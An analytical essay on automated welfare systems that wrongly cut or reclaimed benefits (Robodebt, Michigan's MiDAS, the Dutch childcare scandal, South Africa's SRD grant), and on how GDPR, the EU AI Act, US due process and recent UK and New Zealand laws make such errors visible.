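Allegheny's call workers corrected many wrong scores without discovering that a single fault had caused them. In four larger failures, in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and South Africa, someone identified the problem, often quite early, but claimants waited years for officials to accept it, and those in South Africa are still waiting. Of the four, only the Dutch authorities used a machine-learning model, and most of the damage there had other causes.

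### Robodebt: dividing a year's pay by 26

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 and covered payments going back to the 2010–11 tax year. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a total for the year. The computer divided that total by 26 to get a fortnightly average and compared it with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported, and if they could not, the department demanded repayment.

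Suppose, using invented figures, that Ruth had lived in Australia. She earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the tax year. Then she lost her job, claimed a benefit from January to June and truthfully reported no earnings. The benefit was A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Her pay for the year was 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

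| | What happened | What the computer assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |

The department would have asked Ruth for A$5,850, although she owed nothing. Much the same happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a tax year and then claimed a student benefit for the rest. Amato later brought the court case that ended the scheme.

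Averaging is simple arithmetic, but it assumed that people's income was stable over the year, which was nearly always false. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the official inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that less than 3% of young people who earned money while on a benefit had a stable income over the year. The share was about 5% for people on the main unemployment benefit and at most 10% for parents. Some people had under-reported their pay, so some debts were real. But averaging could not distinguish these people from those who had reported correctly, and claimants had to find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old.

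Government lawyers had spotted the problem before the robodebt scheme began. In November 2014 they advised the Department of Social Services, which set benefit policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. A separate department that ran the payments expected about 867,000 checks to save roughly A$1 billion. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the policy department while the proposal was being drafted.

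Front-line staff saw the error too. In January 2017 the head of the payments department assured employees that the way it assessed income had not changed. The Canberra Times reports that one of them, a Ms Taylor, replied that she was being misled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was looking into the scheme at the time and had the power to expose it. But the anti-corruption commission found that a second senior official intentionally misled that investigation. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department, which had paused the scheme for repairs, restarted it.

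Claimants could win on appeal, but their wins did little to help others. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice* notes that many first-level tribunal decisions rejected averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and they did not bind the department in other cases. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) puts the share of robodebts that tribunals corrected at 0.05%.

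The government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful. The government conceded Amato's case two months later, five years after the first advice. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had broken social security law and often produced wrong results. It linked the scheme to at least three suicides. It referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which found that two had acted corruptly and cleared the other four. Nobody faces prosecution as a result, because important admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

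Compensation has come in two rounds. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the 2020 settlement included A$112 million for 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each. Their lawyers appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says they should receive it before the end of 2026. The total cost exceeds A$2.4 billion, over twice the savings officials hoped for, though much of this is refunds and cancelled debts that the government should never have claimed.

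### MiDAS: a quarter's pay and a ten-day deadline

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made much the same mistake. MiDAS, the software it began using in October 2013, checked for fraud by comparing claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to be hiding March earnings.

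MiDAS then sent the person a short questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using when she found work. If she did not answer within ten days, the software could issue a fraud finding against her without any employee looking at the case. She then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

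Lawyers for unemployed workers were among the first to notice a pattern, because clients kept coming to them with accusations they could not explain. Many had learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund, usually after the 30-day appeal period had passed. A group of workers sued in federal court in 2015, and that year the agency stopped making fully automatic findings. It settled the case in early 2017 and agreed to review the earlier automatic findings.

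The error rate of 93% comes from the agency's first review, which covered about 22,000 automatic findings. A fuller review in 2017 covered about 40,000 and found 85% of them wrong, or some 34,000 false accusations. It also covered about 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. Of those, 44% were wrong, so a person's involvement did not make an accusation reliable. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between their error rates does not measure how many errors staff prevented.

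The agency refunded money to people it had wrongly accused, but compensation for the harm took much longer. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024, and roughly 3,000 people shared it.

The number is so small mainly because of a deadline. Anyone suing the state of Michigan for a loss of this kind must give notice within six months. The plaintiffs sued in September 2015, so the settlement covered people whose money the state had first taken after early March of that year. People who lost their tax refunds in 2014 were too late, and those who had been accused but never paid anything had no loss of property to claim. The deadline shut out many of the earliest victims, who had the least chance of knowing that the software had accused thousands of others, though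 a six-month limit is reasonable when people know who has harmed them and how.

### The Dutch scandal: a risk model and a harsh rule

The Dutch tax authority paid parents advances towards childcare costs and checked their entitlement afterwards. From about 2013, after news reports of organised benefit fraud, it pursued suspects aggressively. It sometimes stopped payments to every family that used a particular childminding agency. Many parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

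The algorithm often blamed for the scandal was a learned risk model that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff, who could not see why it had picked them. For several years its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. However, the model did not decide what a parent owed, and officials chose many of the families through investigations of childminding agencies rather than by risk score.

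The amounts followed from how the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share lost the benefit for the whole year. Suppose Ruth's childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000, and she could document all but €100 of her own €1,000. A proportionate rule might have cut her benefit by 1%, or €90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €9,000.

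The rule explains more of the financial ruin and the model helps to explain who suffered it, so the two faults need different corrections. If the authority had removed citizenship from the model but kept the rule, it would have ruined fewer foreign parents and probably more Dutch ones. Under a proportionate rule, a missing receipt would have cost a family €90, but the authority would still have discriminated when choosing whom to check if it had kept the model.

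The problem lasted because of how officials acted. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, began challenging the authority in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice. When parents asked for their files in 2019, some received many pages of blacked-out text.

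Journalists and two persistent members of parliament kept pursuing the case. In October 2019 the court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law, and a month later an official committee concluded that the authority had been biased against the parents. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. The state has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. The repair effort is costing billions of euros.

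### South Africa's grant: every deposit counts as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency help for people with no income, and now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the result of an automated check as final. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the computer searches government databases for signs of other income or grants, then looks for money coming into the applicant's bank account.

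A bank record shows that money arrived but not why. Suppose an unemployed woman borrows R700 from a cousin to pay for a funeral. The income limit has been R624 a month since 2022, so the loan alone would make her appear ineligible for the grant. A caseworker could resolve this with one question about the deposit, but the system does not provide for that, and appeals are also online-only.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated the target group at 18.3 million people. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process. The very low income limit must also have contributed, since it would have excluded people even if caseworkers had made every decision perfectly. About eight million people receive the grant today.

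Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, went to court in July 2023. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the groups' figures that the database checks wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals fail. Together, these figures suggest that the appeals do not work. If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly excluded, 33 in every 100 should have won, but only one did. The failure rate alone would not show this, because most appeals would also fail if the checks were nearly always right.

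The High Court ruled for the campaigners in January 2025. It declared the online-only rule and the automated bank and database checks unlawful. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes Judge Leonard Twala's finding that officials had stayed within budget by "using the procedural barriers" to keep out people who qualified. If Twala is right, the exclusions helped the people running the system, so they had little reason to look for errors.

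The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports that the Treasury told the Supreme Court of Appeal in August that the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether people too poor to own a phone should have to apply online. The Treasury's concern is serious, but much of that cost would come from paying a larger grant to more people, which has little bearing on whether a loan is income. The court had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons' *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026).

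### Warnings that did not stop the system

| System | Began | Early warnings | Officials accepted the fault | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Government lawyers, 2014; front-line staff, 2017 | November 2019 | More than A$2.4 billion |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Claimants' lawyers, by 2015 | Early 2017 | $20 million, plus refunds |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2013 | A parents' lawyer, 2014; the ombudsman and an internal lawyer, 2017 | Late 2019 | Billions of euros |
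| South African grant | Online-only rules, April 2022 | Campaigners, by July 2023 | Not accepted; appeal pending | None yet |

The faults in the table could all be discovered without analysing a neural network. A payslip was enough to disprove a robodebt, and the South African applicant could have explained her cousin's loan in a sentence. Staff, claimants or their lawyers usually saw the error first, but each saw only a few cases, and the people with access to all the cases had promised savings or were defending a policy.

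Claimants also lacked a way to combine what they knew. An Australian who won at the tribunal had proved only that her own debt was wrong, and the next claimant had to start again. People who receive identical letters at home have no common place to find each other. Dutch parents at least had the childminding agency they shared, which may be one reason González Pérez recognised the pattern so early.

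Delays in correcting an error do more harm when a system works fast. Before Robodebt, Australian staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches between tax and benefit records a year. The new system could send that many notices in a week, and by January 2017 it had sent about 169,000. At the same error rate, a month's delay in acting on a warning could therefore do as much damage as four years of the old process.

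The government would have found the problem before it sent the first letter, rather than five years later, if it had calculated debts by averaging for a few hundred past cases and compared the results with payslips. Most of the remedies proposed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are meant to get such information to people who can act on it. They include better ways for front-line staff to report problems, publication of important tribunal decisions and independent scrutiny of the rules and algorithms. The commission also wants departments to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, which might have made it harder to mislead the 2017 investigation.

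The table includes only errors that came to light, so we cannot use it to estimate how long the typical error lasts. Some errors may never be found. Wisconsin did not check a sample of the holds its model released, and Sweden's regulator closed its inquiry without ruling on a model that had been running for over a decade.

### Do these systems drift towards control?

Dedyaev argues that failures like MiDAS are a routine result of budget politics. Every welfare system both helps people and polices them, and each round of budget pressure pushes it towards control because savings are easier to count than hardship avoided. Once officials have built that control into software and law, only a court, a legislature or a scandal can reverse the shift. Dedyaev calls this an institutional ratchet.

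The best evidence on counting comes from New York, where the labour department announced that it had prevented more than $36 billion of unemployment fraud. When the state's auditor asked for proof, the department could not document the figure and refused to hand over the data needed to test it. Such a figure is politically useful whether or not it is true, and nobody publishes a total of the honest people whose payments stopped.

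The evidence for drift itself is more mixed. Dedyaev scores six American systems at two or three points in time on features such as the quality of appeals and who bears the consequences of a false accusation.

| System | What changed, in Dedyaev's account | Movement towards control |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, MiDAS | Automatic fraud findings replaced the promised service, and appeals became practically inaccessible | Clear |
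| New York, unemployment fraud detection | An emergency tool became permanent, and appeals got worse | Some |
| Illinois, Medicaid plans | A pilot went statewide, and an algorithm assigns a plan to anyone who does not choose one | Some, but without penalties |
| Allegheny County, child protection score | Nothing in nine years, despite heavy criticism | None |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness prevention | Nothing in four years | None |
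| Washington State, young people leaving foster care | The legislature twice strengthened the support | The opposite |

The six cases include one clear example of drift, two partial ones, two systems that did not change and one that moved in the opposite direction. Dedyaev chose each case to illustrate a particular part of the theory, and chose MiDAS because it was the only one where the full cost of reversal was visible. Such a sample can show how drift happens but not how often, so it does not support the conclusion that drift is "routine". Dedyaev admits that quiet changes leave fewer documents than scandals do, and that one person did all the scoring.

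Dedyaev writes that stopping MiDAS took nine years, but also dates its automatic findings to between 2013 and 2015. The agency stopped those findings within about two years, and most of the nine years were spent obtaining compensation. Dedyaev also describes MiDAS as a product of the pandemic when answering the objection that crises cause these failures, but the pandemic began more than six years after MiDAS launched.

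The failures outside that sample only partly support the theory. South Africa's grant fits it well, because screening for the relief programme became stricter as the Treasury limited its budget. Robodebt shows no drift, because its purpose from the first proposal was to recover money. The Dutch system of generous advances did become punitive, but a public scandal about fraud drove the change. Dedyaev expects scandal, among other forces, to push systems back towards support, but it can evidently also make them more punitive.

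The evidence better supports a narrower finding, that an agency will see its errors in its own budget if it has to absorb their cost. According to Dedyaev, officials are already looking there. In Michigan, the accused person paid for the software's mistakes, so the agency could keep making them for nearly two years without any loss showing in its accounts. In Los Angeles County, a wrong prediction gives someone help she did not strictly need, and the model cannot stop a payment or impose a penalty.

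### Errors that leave a record

Defenders of automation can reply that we know so much about these failures because computers made them. An automated system applies a faulty rule to everyone in the same way and usually records each case. When the Australian government finally stopped averaging incomes, it could identify the debts that depended on the method and promise to repay them. Michigan could review more than 60,000 fraud findings and count the wrong ones.

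Scattered human errors are much harder to trace than errors caused by a single coded rule. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. If one rule caused all 500 errors, a programmer who finds it can list the people affected in an afternoon. If 100 caseworkers each made five unrelated mistakes, finding one mistake doesn't help the agency find the other 499. It would have to reread all 10,000 files, which would take 5,000 hours at half an hour each. No agency is likely to do that, so most of the 500 people would never learn that their claims had been wrongly decided.

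*The Automated Welfare State* credits Australia's earlier benefit software with preventing worse errors while the agency was losing experienced staff, and blames Robodebt on haste and bad governance rather than on automation itself. Caseworkers who refuse people on a hunch, as the old Dutch student grant officials sometimes did, have never caused a scandal that led to a royal commission and a settlement, as Robodebt did, but they may well have done a lot of harm in total.

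Keeping records is worthwhile, but they help correct an error only when someone with authority looks for it. Australian officials had the data to test averaging but resisted doing so for five years. Some errors are also easier to reverse than others. Averaging was a formula, so the government could undo it with another formula. Dutch officials had used their own judgement in thousands of family files, and the state has had to assess parents' losses individually, which is one reason the repair has taken so long. A family that lost its home in 2016 also would not get it back through a refund in 2020.

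If South Africa's government loses its appeal, the agency can search its database for applicants it rejected because of a bank deposit and reconsider them. But the campaigners estimate that about 14% of eligible people have no internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). Many of them presumably never applied, so the database would not include them.

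## What can law make visible?

Courts and inquiries exposed most of these failures only after claimants had lost money. Several kinds of law are meant to reveal such faults sooner. They differ in what they reveal, to whom and when, and some no longer apply once an agency puts a person between the software and the claimant.

### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An automatic stop to Ruth's supplement would clearly be such a decision. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's highest court reads the article as a ban in principle, so Ruth would not have to invoke it.

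The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision. Welfare agencies mostly need the third exception. For contracts and consent, the GDPR itself guarantees access to a human reviewer and a chance to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the GDPR requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people, so Ruth's safeguards would depend on her country's parliament.

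When an agency makes decisions covered by Article 22, it also has to tell claimants so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when it collects their data and when they ask. For other decisions, Ruth could still get a copy of her data, but the agency would not clearly owe her an account of how it used them. What she can find out therefore depends largely on what counts as an automated decision.

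That was uncertain until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and pointed out that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that she could get an explanation from neither company, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not have the information.

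The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The legal publisher Mondaq notes that the meaning of "draws strongly" remains open, so it is unclear whether following a score 80% of the time would be enough.

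The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) then dealt with how much explanation people can demand. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had given to each factor and the cut-off points between values. To let her check that these were genuine, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose other scores it had calculated in the same way in the six months before and after hers.

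The court agreed that she was entitled to an explanation, and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), stresses that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. But the court did not give her a right to the formula, since a complicated formula would explain little to most people. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. One way to do this is to say how different data would have changed the result.

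A company also cannot refuse to explain merely by citing trade secrets. According to Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see. The same rule applies to other people's data, so the customer had no automatic right to the comparison that the expert proposed.

Both cases were about private companies, but the GDPR covers public agencies too. National legislation can restrict the right to information for purposes such as social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. An agency could therefore still keep some of its fraud criteria secret, but a blanket refusal like Försäkringskassan's would be harder to defend, at least for decisions that Article 22 covers.

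### A human rights ruling against SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to flag people who might be committing fraud. It combined data from several public bodies on subjects such as work, tax, housing and debt, and investigators then decided what to do. Municipalities used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The state did not tell people when SyRI flagged them, and it refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people might adapt their behaviour.

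In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But because the model was secret, neither the court nor the people flagged could verify how it worked or whether it discriminated. The court left open whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied, but found that a flag significantly affected a person's private life, even though a flag alone did not change a benefit.

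The SyRI ruling is one of the few to stop a welfare system that only advised staff, but it revealed very little about the model. The state did not appeal. It abandoned SyRI without publishing the indicators, so the people the system had flagged still did not learn why.

### The AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers software that only advises. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting attachments, can be exempt from this classification unless they profile people. A fraud score profiles people, though an agency might argue that choosing whom to check is different from assessing eligibility.

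Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that staff can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Suppliers must also make staff aware of automation bias. The agency has to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Before it first uses the system, it must assess who could be harmed and how, how the system will be overseen, and what it will do if things go wrong. The regulator receives this assessment, and a summary appears in a public EU database.

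The database should also include the supplier's instructions, which have to state how accurate the system is. Outsiders could then see a figure that many agencies now withhold, although it might come from the supplier's tests rather than the agency's own cases. Even if a system meets the design requirements, its reviewers could miss most of its errors, as some caseworkers did in the chatbot experiment.

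The agency has to tell Ruth if a high-risk system helps it make decisions about her. If the decision harms her, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than the one under Article 22 because it applies even if a caseworker made the decision.

The EU AI Act's duties for benefit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so claimants probably cannot rely on it before then either. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they change them significantly before that.

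The Act also leaves out most coded rules. It covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, South Africa's bank checks or the all-or-nothing rule that ruined Dutch parents.

### The Idaho and Arkansas care formulas

Americans have no general right to an explanation like the European one. They rely on due process, the guarantee behind *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, and on a court's power to make the state hand over evidence.

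Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. An assessor recorded what each person could do, and a formula turned that record into a yearly budget. In 2011 many people's budgets fell, some by 20% or 30%, although their needs had not changed. The letters announcing the cuts did not explain why. When lawyers from the state branch of the ACLU asked how Idaho had calculated the new amounts, officials said the formula was a trade secret.

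The lawyers sued in 2012, and the court made the state disclose the formula, a spreadsheet that experts could then examine. The records the state started from were so full of errors that it threw away about two-thirds of them. It built the formula on the rest and never properly checked the results. In 2016 a federal judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula set budgets arbitrarily and violated due process. The case covered about 4,000 people. In a settlement, the state agreed to replace the formula.

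Officials in Arkansas did not understand their formula either. Until 2016, nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a person needed. The state then had them ask more than 280 questions and enter the answers into a program, which used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed and using the toilet, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses could tell the people they had assessed only that the computer had decided their hours.

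A federal judge found the state's notices inadequate, but clearer notices would not have revealed the worst fault. De Liban and the algorithm's designer discovered that the software handled diabetes wrongly only when they examined the contractor's programming during the litigation. The software also miscoded cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. In May 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public and invited comments before adopting it.

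The lawsuits in these cases revealed the formula, the data and the programming errors, which is far more than any letter to a claimant would have disclosed. They did so whether or not a nurse or an assessor had also been involved. But the people affected had already lost care, and they waited more than two years in Arkansas and about five in Idaho. They also needed free lawyers who were willing to learn how the formulas worked. Someone whom a model selects for review has not lost a benefit, so due process gives her much weaker grounds for a challenge.

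### Decisions reserved for civil servants

An older safeguard in US law governs who makes the decision. The Social Security Act of 1935 originally left states free to choose their staff. Ho and colleagues describe how payments then ran weeks late and politicians gave jobs to their supporters. From 1939, states had to hire benefit staff on merit.

In unemployment insurance, the requirement covers only tasks that are "inherently governmental", not everyone who works for a benefits agency. One commentator considered that term impossible to define precisely. Federal policy once treated data processing as commercial rather than governmental, a service that agencies should buy from contractors. That made sense when computers stored records and printed letters, but software that recommends a decision fits both categories.

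The US Department of Labor's guidance contradicts itself on this point. A January 2021 letter to states allowed only civil servants to advise claimants on eligibility, analyse facts to determine eligibility or make the determination. It also barred automated findings of fraud or overpayment, presumably because of Michigan. Read literally, the letter would prohibit a chatbot from telling Ruth whether her overtime counts as income, and might prohibit a tool that analyses her file for a caseworker. Yet the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states let a computer decide simple issues, as long as the facts "lead to only one conclusion".

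The rules for SNAP are narrower. Civil servants must conduct the interviews and certify applicants. A study for the USDA took this to mean that a worker must make the final decision in every case, although the regulation does not use those words. In its 2024 guidance on advanced automation, the USDA said little about staffing and relied mainly on a rule that states must report substantial increases in automation to federal officials. The rule does not limit what states may automate.

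Ho and colleagues argue that the uncertainty leaves states to choose between breaking staffing rules and missing deadlines. The staffing rules make an identifiable official responsible for the decision, which is useful when something goes wrong. But they reveal almost nothing about the software, and the official may understand it as little as the nurses in Arkansas did.

### Britain and New Zealand permit more automation

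Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to automate significant decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matter for disability benefits.

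The government argued that the old rule was confusing and discouraged useful automation. Campaigners objected that the Act turns a general ban into a general permission, leaves it to individuals to notice mistakes, and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The change may matter less for benefits than for other services. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, notes that the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed computers to make benefit decisions, though it presumed a person was responsible for them. Claimants are also entitled to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal. A minister told Parliament in 2025 that DWP's automations had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. That is less than five minutes per claim, which suggests that most of the automations did small, routine tasks.

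New Zealand's welfare ministry could previously automate decisions only on a short list of subjects. The Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* removed that list, and the ministry can now approve an automated system to "make any decision" under the legislation it administers. Parliament passed the bill under urgency in late May 2026 without inviting public submissions, and the main provisions took effect on 1 July.

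Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that automating these would free staff to help people into work. She promised that software would not make decisions requiring discretion. The ministry has said it will not use generative AI, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

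Critics reply that the power is much wider than the promise. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) argues that the ministry decides what is straightforward, and that many disabilities fluctuate in ways a fixed rule cannot capture. The ministry also writes the standard that governs its automation. The new law requires the standard to cover bias, accuracy, transparency and human oversight, among other things. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about the standard, but neither can veto it. The Ministry of Social Development's official disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), acknowledges that the Privacy Commissioner's office was still concerned about such a general power.

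CCS Disability Action also argues that a system designed to save money will tend to refuse people. The ministry expects the wider automation package to save NZ$158 million over five years. The government expects to save a further NZ$54.5 million on a hardship payment, but this is weaker support for the critics' case because software may not be to blame for those cuts. Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* reports that the ministry is removing automation from some reapplications for that payment. The group's comparison with the EU also overstates the reach of the AI Act, which would probably not cover New Zealand's coded rules.

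The Ministry of Social Development publishes a notice when it starts using an approved system. For example, its *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) states in plain words that software will review two benefits for children's carers, continue payments for those who confirm online that nothing has changed, and suspend payments for those who do not reply in time. A carer can learn more from this notice than from many of DWP's transparency records, but it gives no error rate and appeared on the day the system started.

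Critics in New Zealand often cite Robodebt, but Australia has not finished its own reforms. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted these recommendations, but Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* reports that it has not legislated them three years later. However, a new tribunal opened in October 2024 and must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, so a department can no longer lose the same argument repeatedly without the public finding out.

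The delay has probably already harmed people. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically.

### When the reviewer is only nominal

An agency could avoid some of these laws by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

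| Legal tool | What it reveals | Who learns it, and when | Does it cover software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and right of access | How the system used a person's data | The claimant, usually after the decision | Only if the decision relies heavily on it |
| Human rights law, as in SyRI | Whether the safeguards are adequate | The public, after a lawsuit | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Purpose, accuracy and risks; reasons for a decision | The public before use; the claimant afterwards | Yes, but not most coded rules |
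| US due process | The formula, data and code | The court and the parties, after a loss | Yes, if someone loses a benefit |
| US staffing rules | That a state is automating more | Federal officials, when the state reports it | Unclear |
| UK Act of 2025 | That software made the decision | The claimant, after the decision | Not if a person was meaningfully involved |
| New Zealand Act of 2026 | Which tasks the ministry automates | The public, when the system starts | Not if a person was substantially involved |

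European courts have narrowed the gap. Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court applied the ruling to the employment service's jobseeker algorithm. A lower court had accepted the algorithm because advisers had the final say. The higher court sent the case back because the test was how far the score determined the advisers' decisions in practice. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court examined what human reviewers had done when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts, and judged the reviewers' role little more than symbolic.

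These rulings make it risky for an agency to rely on a reviewer who has no real influence, but it is still difficult to prove that a reviewer has none. Suppose a score is right in 95 of 100 cases. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 95 times, and one who approved everything without reading the files would agree 100 times. A high rate of agreement therefore proves little, and a court would need to know what happened in the other five cases. It could ask how long reviewers spent on each file and whether they could open the original documents, but the agency holds that information, and Ruth might not know there was a score.

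The test also makes Article 22 less likely to apply to a poor model than to an accurate one that staff usually follow, because if staff reject most of the poor model's suggestions, their decisions do not draw strongly on it. People whom the poor model flags may still have their payments delayed while staff sort out its mistakes. A court could treat the referral itself as a decision with serious effects, and the SyRI judgment supports that view, but the CJEU has not settled the point for welfare. Britain's new wording leaves similar questions open, because a caseworker can be meaningfully involved in refusing an advance without having helped choose whose advance to delay.

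### What one explanation leaves out

Even if Ruth gets a full explanation, it may not reveal an error that affects thousands of people. New Zealand had a clear example of this in 2026, under an earlier law that requires yearly checks on many benefits. The ministry had intended pensioners to keep a winter energy payment even if they missed a check, but the legislation did not provide for this, so the system suspended the payment.

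The payments began on 28 April, and two days later a member of staff asked about a suspension. Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* reports that staff, claimants and MPs' offices asked more questions over the next three months and were repeatedly told that the system was working as the legislation intended. This correctly explained each case, since the software had followed the law. But nobody treated the cases as one problem, and senior managers did not learn of it until 13 August, when more than 16,000 people had already lost payments.

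The same checks caused a second failure, which explanations would have exposed more easily. The ministry had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did. Staff fell behind, and the ministry suspended some people whose replies it had received but not yet processed. Anyone who had replied would have seen that a letter saying "you did not respond" was wrong. The government itself did not know how common these suspensions were. Crimp (2026), in *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*, reports that the prime minister told Parliament he was confident that nobody had lost a payment because of processing delays, and that he apologised the following week.

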